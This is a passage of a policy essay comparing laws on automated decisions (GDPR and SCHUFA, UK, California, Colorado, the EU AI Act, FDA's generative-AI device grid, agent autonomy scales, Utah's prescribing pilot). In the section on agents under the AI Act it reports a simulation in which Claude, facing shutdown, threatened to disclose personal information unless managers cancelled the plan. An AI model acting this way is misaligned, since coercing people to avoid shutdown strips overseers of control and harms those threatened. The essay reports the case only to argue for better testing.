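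In 2020 Tesla told the California DMV that its software for driving on city streets was level 2, but its advertising had given a different impression. A commercial from before McGee's purchase said that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons". As with the trading signals in *Vartuli*, the marketing undercut the human judgment that the legal category relied on. However, there is no evidence that McGee saw the commercial, and he did not think that statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had influenced his purchase.

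In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the California DMV announced on 16 December 2025 that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for systems that needed a human driver. It gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving.

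Insurance Journal reported in *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) that the DMV would let Tesla avoid the penalty if it either stopped using the name or confirmed that its cars could operate without active human monitoring. Tesla dropped the name from its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had avoided suspension.

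Tesla objected that no customer had come forward with a complaint. It has also sued to overturn the ruling, which Tesla says unfairly portrays it as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. In a separate case, a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing Tesla's California customers to bring class actions over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

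Defenders of the performer test can reply that an authorisation scheme checks the "self-driving" label. In the UK, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires each authorisation to identify the features that the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, considers to satisfy the self-driving test. A carmaker therefore cannot give its customers immunity by printing "self-driving" in a brochure. The minister must be satisfied that the feature works safely in the stated domain, and a company must accept continuing responsibility for it.

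This reply works well against companies that overstate what their systems can do, but less well against those that understate it. A maker that never applies for authorisation can keep selling its system as assistance, even if the system drives for hours without a correction and customers have stopped watching. The self-driving test itself refers to what the design is meant to do. The restrictions on marketing make this strategy less profitable, and a verdict like *Benavides* could add a cost, though usually only after a crash.

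Regulators could better judge who is driving by checking whether drivers actually supervise. Since 2024, UN Regulation 171 has required shared-control systems to monitor the driver's attention and respond when it lapses. Manufacturers can also record how people use these systems, as Tesla did with McGee's 23 lockouts. If those records showed that many drivers habitually looked away, a regulator could require stricter monitoring or a narrower operating domain before anyone was hurt. Proposals to grade software agents by autonomy need a similar check, because an agent's developer can also describe a user as supervising when that user rarely looks.

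## How much an output weighs in a decision about a person

When a loan officer approves or refuses every applicant as a credit score suggests, the officer is formally the decision-maker, but the software determines the result. Under several laws on automated decisions about people, it therefore matters how much the software's output contributed to a decision, as well as who made it. The rationale is that advice people reliably follow should carry the same duties as a decision.

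This view is especially strong in lending, hiring and housing, because the person who can reject bad advice is not the person it harms. An investor who follows a bad tip loses their own money, but when a lender follows a bad score, the applicant goes without the loan and may never learn that software played a part. The lender's staff have little to lose by agreeing with the score. A law that covered only fully automatic refusals would also be easy to avoid, since a lender could have an employee click "refuse" whenever the software recommended it.

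Suppose a lender uses a program to score 100 loan applicants and recommend approving or refusing each one. A loan officer sees each applicant's score and file, makes the final decision, and follows the recommendation in 97 cases. The law may treat the program as an adviser or a decision-maker, depending on where the lender operates and, in some places, on what the officer does before agreeing.

### The SCHUFA judgment

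Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

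On 7 December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (C-634/21), the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the exemption that the word "solely" had seemed to give any process with a human at the end of it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

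The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. No human took part in that calculation, so it was solely automated. The Court then considered whether the score itself significantly affected OQ, given that a lender stood in between. It relied on the referring German court's finding that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. It concluded that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

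The Court also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would lose their protection because two companies had divided the work. The agency would not have to give the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions, because it would not have made a decision. The lender could not provide the explanation either, because it would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

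This argument about the gap is the most persuasive part of the judgment. The Court did not have to decide whether a bank employee's involvement was real or a formality, because it placed the decision earlier, before any employee was involved. But it is also hard to decide whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judgment gives no threshold, and the answer depends on the lender's behaviour, which the agency may not be able to observe. The same calculation would be a decision about applicants to a bank that almost always follows the score, but only information about applicants to a bank that treats it as one item among many.

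The Court clarified the ruling's practical value in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused someone a contract worth 10 euros a month based on an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough.

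If our lender buys its scores from an agency, 97 cases in 100 very probably meets the *SCHUFA* standard, since it is close to "almost all cases". If the lender calculates the scores itself, the outcome is less certain. The gap that worried the Court does not arise, because the same company knows the scoring method and makes the decision. The case would then depend on the loan officer's role. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

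### Human involvement in the UK and California

The UK wrote a similar idea into legislation with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new provisions, in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may specify in regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

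If the lender's officers followed the score in 97 cases, that would be relevant to whether they were meaningfully involved but would not settle it. They probably were if they read each file, understood the score and could explain why they agreed with it, and probably were not if they cleared an application every 40 seconds. Failing this test also has milder consequences than in the EU. Unless the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, the lender may generally continue to automate the decision, provided it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

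California sets out in more detail what the human must do. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology, finalised in 2025 under the state's privacy act, impose their main duties from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the regulations apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A human is involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

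A lender whose officers do all of this is outside the rules, even if they agree with the score in all 100 cases. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, such as a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The California regulator dropped that category in 2025, deciding not to regulate influential advice.

California's test lets a business know in advance whether it complies, because the business controls its officers' training, authority and workload. But an officer can go through every step and still be unwilling to disagree with the software. The test may matter less for ordinary consumer lenders, because the state's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers much of what lenders collect from people who apply for personal loans.

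### Material influence in Colorado

Colorado does regulate influential advice. In 2024 it passed a broad AI Act that never took effect. Legislators introduced a narrower replacement on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still listed its effective date as 1 January 2027.

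Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to technology whose output helps "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, if the output materially influences a consequential decision. A consequential decision affects whether, and on what terms, a person gets education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services. An output materially influences the decision if it is more than a minor factor and also affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The 2024 Act required only that an output be capable of altering the outcome.

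A lender that uses such a tool must tell applicants so. Within 30 days of refusing an applicant, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The applicant may then correct inaccurate data and ask for "meaningful human review", which the lender must offer to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a business 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

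Influence was hard to define, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two standards for it. Under Standard 1, the law would cover an output unless its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental, even if other factors mattered more. Standard 2 would also exempt an output if other, independent information had played a significantly larger role. Both standards presumed influence if the decision-maker saw a score about the applicant before or while deciding and then reached a decision consistent with it.

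The standards differed in how a lender could rebut the presumption. Standard 1 mentioned evidence that the officer had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, rebuttal depended on whether the officer had analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood the subject well enough to do so, and had the authority to decide. The department's October draft adopted Standard 2.

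The attorney general adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, in the hiring newsletter Staney (2026). Under the rules as Staney quotes them, a tool is presumed to have influenced a decision if it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the organisation reviews that output before or during the decision. To rebut this, an employer needs evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree. On that reading, the presumption would apply to our lender in all 100 cases, because its officers saw the score each time. That includes the three cases in which they disagreed with the program, although the lender could probably show easily that the score did not determine those.

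The four laws reach different results for the same loan officers:

| Law | What matters | The lender that follows the score in 97 of 100 cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Whether the lender draws strongly on the score | An outside agency's score is very probably itself a decision | Has applied since May 2018 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Whether a person was meaningfully involved | Depends on the officers' work; if it is a formality, safeguards apply | In force since February 2026 |
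| California: privacy regulations | Whether a person understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Outside the rules if the officers do all three | Main duties from 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Whether the output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome | Presumed covered, but the lender may rebut this | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

### Agreement is not the same as influence

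The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Standard 2 but opposed the presumption attached to it in the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber that the presumption confused correlation with causation. A trained officer may reach the same conclusion as the software because both are right. The more accurate the software, the more often this will happen, so the presumption would penalise accuracy. Crenshaw also pointed out that the statute requires an output to affect the outcome, which agreement alone does not show.

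How often a lender follows a score does not show how much the score affects its decisions. Two lenders might each follow the score in 97 of 100 cases. Without seeing it, the first lender's officers would have agreed with it in 90 cases, so the score changed at least seven decisions. The second lender's officers would have agreed in 97 cases anyway, so it may have changed none. Only a comparison with decisions made without the score would show this difference.

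The overall agreement rate can also hide what happens to the people the law is meant to protect. Suppose the program recommends refusing 20 of the 100 applicants, and the officers disagree with it on three, for 97% agreement. If all three disagreements turn refusals into approvals, the officers overturn 15% of the program's refusals, which suggests real scrutiny. If all three turn approvals into refusals, nobody the program rejected gets a loan.

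But a presumption only determines who has to produce the evidence, and the lender is better placed to do so because a rejected applicant cannot know what the officer read or for how long. The statute also expressly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions about material influence, which weakens the Chamber's legal argument. If the presumption wrongly applies to a careful lender, the lender mostly has to provide notices, explanations and an occasional second review, and it may go on using the score. The Chamber is right to complain that the state published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs, since the acceptable amount of overinclusion depends on them.

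Lenders could measure a score's influence more directly by hiding it in a random sample of applications until officers have recorded a decision. This is close to the evidence that Standard 1 described. It is also more informative than Standard 2's inquiry into what else the officer reviewed, because an officer who has already seen the score may read the whole file and still interpret every ambiguous item in light of it. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also accepted "other contemporaneous evidence", which could presumably include such a record.

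Explaining the influence is harder still if the software is a language model. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organisation would break the law if it could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision or used the applicant's data. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord charges a larger deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100, which is based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. The landlord can explain both the score's influence and the data behind it. But a language model that reads a 30-page application and answers "I would choose someone else" may give reasons that did not produce its answer.

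Fixed cut-offs are another complication. Crenshaw argued that simple "if-then" rules set by people should not count as covered technology, because such tools exercise no discretion. That is sensible for a rule such as "no grants above an income of $75,000", where a person has made the policy and the computer only compares two numbers. It is much less convincing when the policy is to refuse everyone with a machine-generated score below 580, because the program that calculates the score determines who falls below the cut-off, even though a person chose it.

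### The EU AI Act

The AI Act avoids some of these difficulties because its main category, the AI system, does not depend on who makes the final decision. The definition covers software that infers from its inputs what output to produce, and it lists both recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs. A program that advises the loan officer and one that refuses applicants by itself are both AI systems.

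Most of the Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. The annex also lists evaluating people's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud. The lender's program is therefore high-risk whether its officers follow it in 97 cases or in 50.

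Influence returns in an exemption. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision-making. This can apply to software that:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
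- does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The lender could use a program that extracts income figures from payslips without it counting as high-risk, but a program that estimates whether the applicant will repay would be high-risk. Colorado similarly excludes tools that only summarise, organise, translate, draft or route information for human review. In both laws the distinction is sensible but less firm than it looks, because a summary that recommends nothing can still change the outcome as much as a low score if it omits an applicant's recent pay rise.

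Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

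These requirements resemble California's test for human involvement. But California exempts a system from its rules if a human can analyse and change the result, while the AI Act keeps the system regulated and treats the human as one of its safeguards. The European arrangement is better suited to recommendations, because the software itself must still meet standards even if the reviewer is tired, rushed or too trusting. Much of the research on human oversight suggests that reviewers usually defer to software, so California may be exempting systems because of a safeguard that doesn't work.

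The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law the Council approved on 29 June 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU's safety laws. Until then, an applicant in the EU must rely mainly on the GDPR.

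### Agents under the AI Act

The AI Act covers both recommendations and decisions, so it might handle AI agents without much trouble. Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet take roughly this view in *Ahead of the Curve*, a 2025 report for the think tank The Future Society. They argue that the Act already governs agents through its rules on general-purpose models and high-risk systems, even though its drafters did not have agents in mind. The European Commission's guidance likewise treats an agent as an AI system that contains a general-purpose model.

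Oueslati also co-wrote *Regulating AI Agents* with Gardhouse and a third author, and that paper is considerably more critical. They still accept that most agents are AI systems under the Act, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the Act's duties fit agents. They find gaps in its treatment of performance, misuse, access, privacy and oversight.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that accuracy makes sense for a credit-scoring model, whose predictions developers can compare with actual repayments, but not for many of the tasks people give to agents. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and no single allocation is correct. The example is sound, but the problem has little to do with agency, because it would also arise with a program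 that only recommended an allocation or with a human housing officer.

Their argument is stronger where an agent achieves its goal by unacceptable means. In a simulation, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal to promote at a fictional company. Claude learned from internal emails that managers planned to shut it down, and it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A test that measured only whether the agent reached its goal would not count this threat as an error. Software that only produces scores cannot fail this way, so accuracy tests designed for scores leave out much of what matters once the software can send emails.

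Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains little on the malicious use of agents. They acknowledge that the Code of Practice for general-purpose models requires developers of the most capable models to take extensive precautions. The code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duties. The gap is therefore smaller for the models than for the systems that other companies build on them.

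They criticize the Act for doing little to ensure that the benefits of agents are fairly distributed. Unequal access may well become a serious problem, since a tenant without an agent could be at a disadvantage against a landlord who has one. But a law modelled on product safety is not an obvious way to solve it. Vehicle safety rules, for example, don't determine who can afford a car.

Osmond and Jego object to how the Act divides responsibility between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it. They argue that this division fails if a deployer takes a freely available model, runs it in a loop of tool calls and connects it to a live database, because the deployer has then given the agent most of its power to act. They say the Act offers no clear framework for such combinations.

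That overstates the problem in at least one case. Under the Act as amended in 2026, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The original provider must then cooperate, for example by supplying technical documentation and describing known failures, unless it clearly ruled out adapting the system to a high-risk use. But the rule depends on a change of purpose, so adding tools does not by itself trigger it. A company could let an assistant delete files or spend money without moving it into any high-risk area.

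### Acts that are not decisions about a person

Gardhouse and colleagues open their article with an agent that would probably not be subject to any of the Act's high-risk duties. Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine business in its office, where it sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version did better there, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Annex III does not cover running a vending machine, so the requirements of accuracy and human oversight would not apply, whether or not they suit such an agent.

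Most of what people ask agents to do also involves no decision about whether a person may have a loan, a job or a home. An assistant makes no such decision when it invests its user's 40,000 euros badly, deletes the wrong folder or sends a confidential email to a competitor. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", but only one that concerns a consumer's access to the listed services or the terms they get. GDPR Article 22 isn't limited to listed areas, but it applies only to decisions about a person. These laws regulate what institutions decide about people, while an agent mostly carries out what its own user wants.

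Legislators could extend the influence test to those acts, but they should hesitate, because influence is a good reason for regulation mainly where one person relies on the advice and another bears the consequences. A client who accepts 97 of an adviser's 100 recommendations may just have a good adviser. If that rate turned advice into a decision, the adviser would take on a portfolio manager's duties because the client trusted them, while an adviser whose clients ignored half the recommendations would not. The client can also compare the results with what they wanted and change advisers, whereas a rejected borrower cannot dismiss the lender's credit agency.

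People sometimes use general-purpose agents to make decisions about other people. Suppose a landlord with one flat in Denver gives an assistant twelve rental applications, asks it to pick a tenant, and follows its recommendation without reading the applications. California's rules would not cover a similar landlord there, because they generally apply only to businesses that have annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such threshold, so the Denver landlord would owe the eleven rejected applicants an explanation.

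The assistant's terms of use probably do not protect the landlord. Colorado excludes technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language only if its usage policy prohibits its use in consequential decisions and no person configures or intends it for such a decision. The landlord clearly intended that use. The terms may protect the company that supplies the assistant, since Colorado requires developers to provide documentation only if they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for such decisions. The landlord would then have to explain the choice without knowing how the assistant made it.

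## Scales of autonomy and harm in place of a single line

Each of the five tests so far sorts software into two groups, so a small change in a product can make a large legal difference. For example, a medical program that lists several treatments can fall outside US device law, while one that names a single treatment remains a device. Some regulators and researchers would rather grade software by how independently it acts and how much harm its mistakes could do, and impose more duties at higher grades.

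The FDA explored this approach in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it published on 18 August 2026. The paper sets no policy. On the paper's web page, the agency explains that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not address whether the FDA has the legal power to adopt the ideas in it.

### The FDA's two axes

The discussion paper grades each function of a product on two axes, activity and consequence. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions on the activity axis. The lowest is giving non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack. The second is giving information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The third is acting under a health professional's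 supervision, for instance by prescribing a drug, and the fourth is acting fully autonomously. The consequence axis runs from limited to severe, based on the harm that could result if someone relied on a wrong output.

The FDA's examples show how the axes interact. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes their places on the grid:

| What the software does | Type of function | Risk on the FDA's grid | What a bad error could cause |
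|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advice | Low | An itchy rash that lasts longer |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Advice | High | An untreated heart attack |
| Advises how to adjust long-acting insulin | Advice | High | Dangerously low blood sugar |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Autonomous action | Lower than the stroke example | Side effects or an allergic reaction |
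| Starts an order set for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke | Autonomous action | Higher than the strep example | Bleeding in the brain |

An order set is a standard group of instructions for tests, drugs and monitoring that take effect together. The FDA's comparisons do not directly rank the insulin advice against the strep prescription, but they suggest the advice can be riskier.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the insulin program gives 1,000 wrong recommendations, patients follow 800 of them, and one in ten of those causes a serious episode of low blood sugar, for a total of 80 serious injuries. Suppose the strep program also issues 1,000 wrong prescriptions and all of them take effect, but only one in a hundred causes serious harm, for a total of 10. Patients' freedom to ignore the insulin advice prevented 20 injuries, but the advice still caused eight times as many as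 the strep prescriptions. For the two programs to be equally harmful, patients would have to reject nine out of ten wrong insulin recommendations, which is a lot to expect of people who asked because they did not know the dose.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. More autonomy means less oversight, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. But neither axis measures how often the software is wrong, so a program that errs once in 20 cases has the same position on the grid as one that errs once in 10,000 if they do the same job. This omission is defensible if the position only determines how much testing the developer must do, because nobody knows the error rate until the testing is done.

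The FDA is also considering whether to place some functions higher because their users can't check the output. Patients are one such group, and the agency also asks about generalists who use a tool meant for specialists. Laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing might move up the consequence axis for the same reason, even though a measurement contains no instruction to act. The concern is sound but seems to belong on the other axis. A wrong glucose reading does the same damage to a doctor's patient as to someone measuring at home, but the doctor is more likely to notice the error.

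### Disclaimers and long conversations

The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. According to the law firm Hall Render in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even without words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, "People with readings like yours usually take 14 units" is almost as much of an instruction as "take 14 units".

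A disclaimer doesn't change this much. Innolitics takes the paper to establish that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output that directs action less directive, while Crowell & Moring say the FDA is still considering this. Innolitics's reading is the better policy. A patient who asks about insulin at 11 p.m. probably can't reach a doctor before the dose is due, so the number on the screen is the only advice they have. The disclaimer would matter more if the software withheld the number.

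Conversations make it harder to place a chatbot on a scale because its function can change from one answer to the next. Suppose a patient asks what long-acting insulin does, reports three high morning readings, and then asks whether 14 units would be better than 12. The first answer is general information, and the third directs a dose. The FDA is considering how to assess such products over realistic conversations instead of one answer at a time. Assessing whole conversations would stop a developer from classifying a product by its mildest output, though someone would still have to decide which conversations are realistic.

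A developer could keep the product low on the activity axis by making it refuse every personal question, but the FDA would count that as a failure too. One of the paper's proposed tests checks whether a product stays within its intended scope when users try to push it further, and it penalises needless refusals. The FDA takes a similar view of needless advice to seek care. If 1,000 people report chest pain and 50 of them are having heart attacks, a program that sends all 1,000 to an emergency department misses no heart attacks but sends 950 people unnecessarily. Those visits can crowd out urgent cases, and patients learn to ignore the program.

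None of this replaces the FDA's current test for software that advises clinicians. The four statutory criteria still determine whether such software is a device, and the grid would apply only to functions that are devices. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the new paper uses ideas about human judgment and independent review similar to those in the current test, but that the two frameworks do not match precisely.

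### What a higher position would require

Under the FDA's proposal, a function's position would influence how much evidence its maker needs. The agency compares the process to how doctors qualify. Software would first undergo standardised tests of its medical knowledge, safety and communication. For agents, the tests could check whether the software detects that a tool has failed and whether it stops for a human before doing something irreversible. The maker would test the finished product, with its instructions and safeguards, because the language model might behave differently outside that product.

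The maker would then confirm the results in clinical conditions. For a low-risk function, running the software on old patient records might be enough. A more demanding test is shadow deployment, in which the software works on live cases but nobody acts on its output. An insulin program could calculate doses for a month while doctors prescribed as usual, and researchers could then compare the two sets of doses. The most demanding test is a prospective study, which follows patients whose care the software affects.

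The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the answer because it sells engineering and regulatory services to makers of such devices. Its argument works well for software whose supplier keeps updating the underlying model, because evidence about the old version may no longer apply. But monitoring finds an error after it has reached a patient, so the exchange makes more sense for conditions like poison ivy than for strokes. Lenz adds that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

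The paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or, as Covington points out, how the grid relates to the existing device classes I to III. Covington expects formal policy to take several months or years, based on the FDA's earlier work on AI. That work began with a discussion paper in 2019, and key guidance came only years after a 2021 action plan. Individual decisions may come sooner. In 2020, the agency approved the first plans for changing AI products without a new submission, well before it had guidance on such plans.

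### What commenters asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society published *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. In its comment letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported grading devices by independence and consequences, but said the FDA's paper gives makers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a device on either scale. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples, and warned that a grid could create sharp jumps in regulatory burden, which would encourage companies to design products around the grid's boundaries instead of the risks.

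The Chamber is right that criteria are missing, but its two requests are hard to satisfy together. Objective criteria create boundaries, since a product either meets them or doesn't. The FDA can satisfy both only if the duties on either side of each boundary are nearly the same.

The Chamber also wants the grid not to be used in decisions about a device's class or route to market, which existing law governs. This would limit how far a scale could replace the older lines. A maker would first argue about whether its software is a device, then about its class, and then about its place on the grid.

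The Chamber objects to treating a function as riskier only because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that prepares information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing medication immediately. The activity axis already accounts for most of this real difference. But even when a tool recommends the same wrong dose to both, a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice the error. A presumption of higher risk that makers can rebut with evidence from actual patients would be fairer than a fixed rule or no rule.

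The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, also called for oversight based on risk, to protect patients while supporting responsible innovation. Agreement on risk-based oversight doesn't settle who should bear the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. That position conflicts with a grid that ranks supervised action as safer than autonomous action, unless doctors have the time and information to supervise.

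Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and fear confusion between regulators. U.S. states license doctors while the FDA regulates products, and software that prescribes drugs does not clearly fall under either authority.

### Autonomy levels for agents

Researchers have proposed scales for AI agents in general, most of which measure only autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the first level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the second, the user is a collaborator who shares planning and tasks with the agent, and at the third, a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences or expertise. At the fourth, the user is an approver who hears from the agent mainly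 when it is stuck or about to do something risky. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can watch and stop the agent but has no other part in the work. Mills's five roles for consumers in UK finance have the same endpoints.

These levels measure how much the designers let an agent do without its user, which they can choose independently of its capability. A very capable model can therefore work at the first level, and a weak one at the fifth. This makes the scale useful for describing a product, and Feng and colleagues suggest that third parties could certify an agent's level. But the levels don't measure harm. An agent that sorts holiday photos and one that moves a company's money could both be at the fifth level, with the user as an observer.

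Interface's classification also concerns the user's control, but Interface uses it to divide liability between user and developer, so it must accurately reflect the control a user has in practice. Under either scale, a developer could call the user an approver because the product displays approval requests, even if most users accept them without reading them. Carmakers can understate a driving system's level in the same way.

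Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026), published in January, comes closer to the FDA's approach. It is voluntary and addresses organisations that deploy agents in any sector. It recommends that they consider how likely an agent is to go wrong and how serious the result could be. Autonomy is one of several factors, which also include whether the agent can reach sensitive data, whether it can change information or only read it, and whether its actions can be reversed.

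Reversibility is a useful addition because it separates actions that a scale of autonomy treats alike. If an investor's agent sells 200 shares by mistake, the investor can buy them back, perhaps at a higher price. If the agent transfers the proceeds to a fraudster, the money may be gone. Each action might take a single tool call and need no approval. Singapore's framework suggests requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action, and limiting in advance which tools and data the agent can use.

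| Scale | What it measures | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | How independently a function acts, and the harm from a wrong output | Deciding how much evidence and monitoring a medical device needs |
| Feng and colleagues | The role that the design leaves to the user | Describing and certifying agents |
| Interface | How much control the user keeps | Dividing liability between user and developer |
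| Singapore's framework | The likelihood and impact of errors, including whether they are reversible | Helping organisations choose limits and checkpoints |

A regulator therefore can't take a level from one scale and attach another scale's duties to it. "Level 4" in Feng and colleagues' scheme may be sensible for sorting photos but reckless for paying invoices.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

A product can also move along a scale as evidence accumulates. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the possible harm from the start. Human oversight loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the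 first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and checks a weekly sample from then on.

The software can stay the same while the legal description of its output changes. For the first 100 patients, the AI in effect makes recommendations, because no prescription takes effect until the physician approves it. From the 101st patient on, its prescriptions take effect without a further human step.

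This is a sensible way to introduce an agent that acts, because the early approvals protect patients and produce evidence, though only a modest amount. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%, since software with that rate would get through 100 cases without one about one time in 20. After 500 cases without a serious error, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. Those rates may be acceptable for acne cream but would not be for clot-dissolving drugs, so a regulator that copied Utah's stages for a riskier drug would need to require more reviewed prescriptions at each stage.

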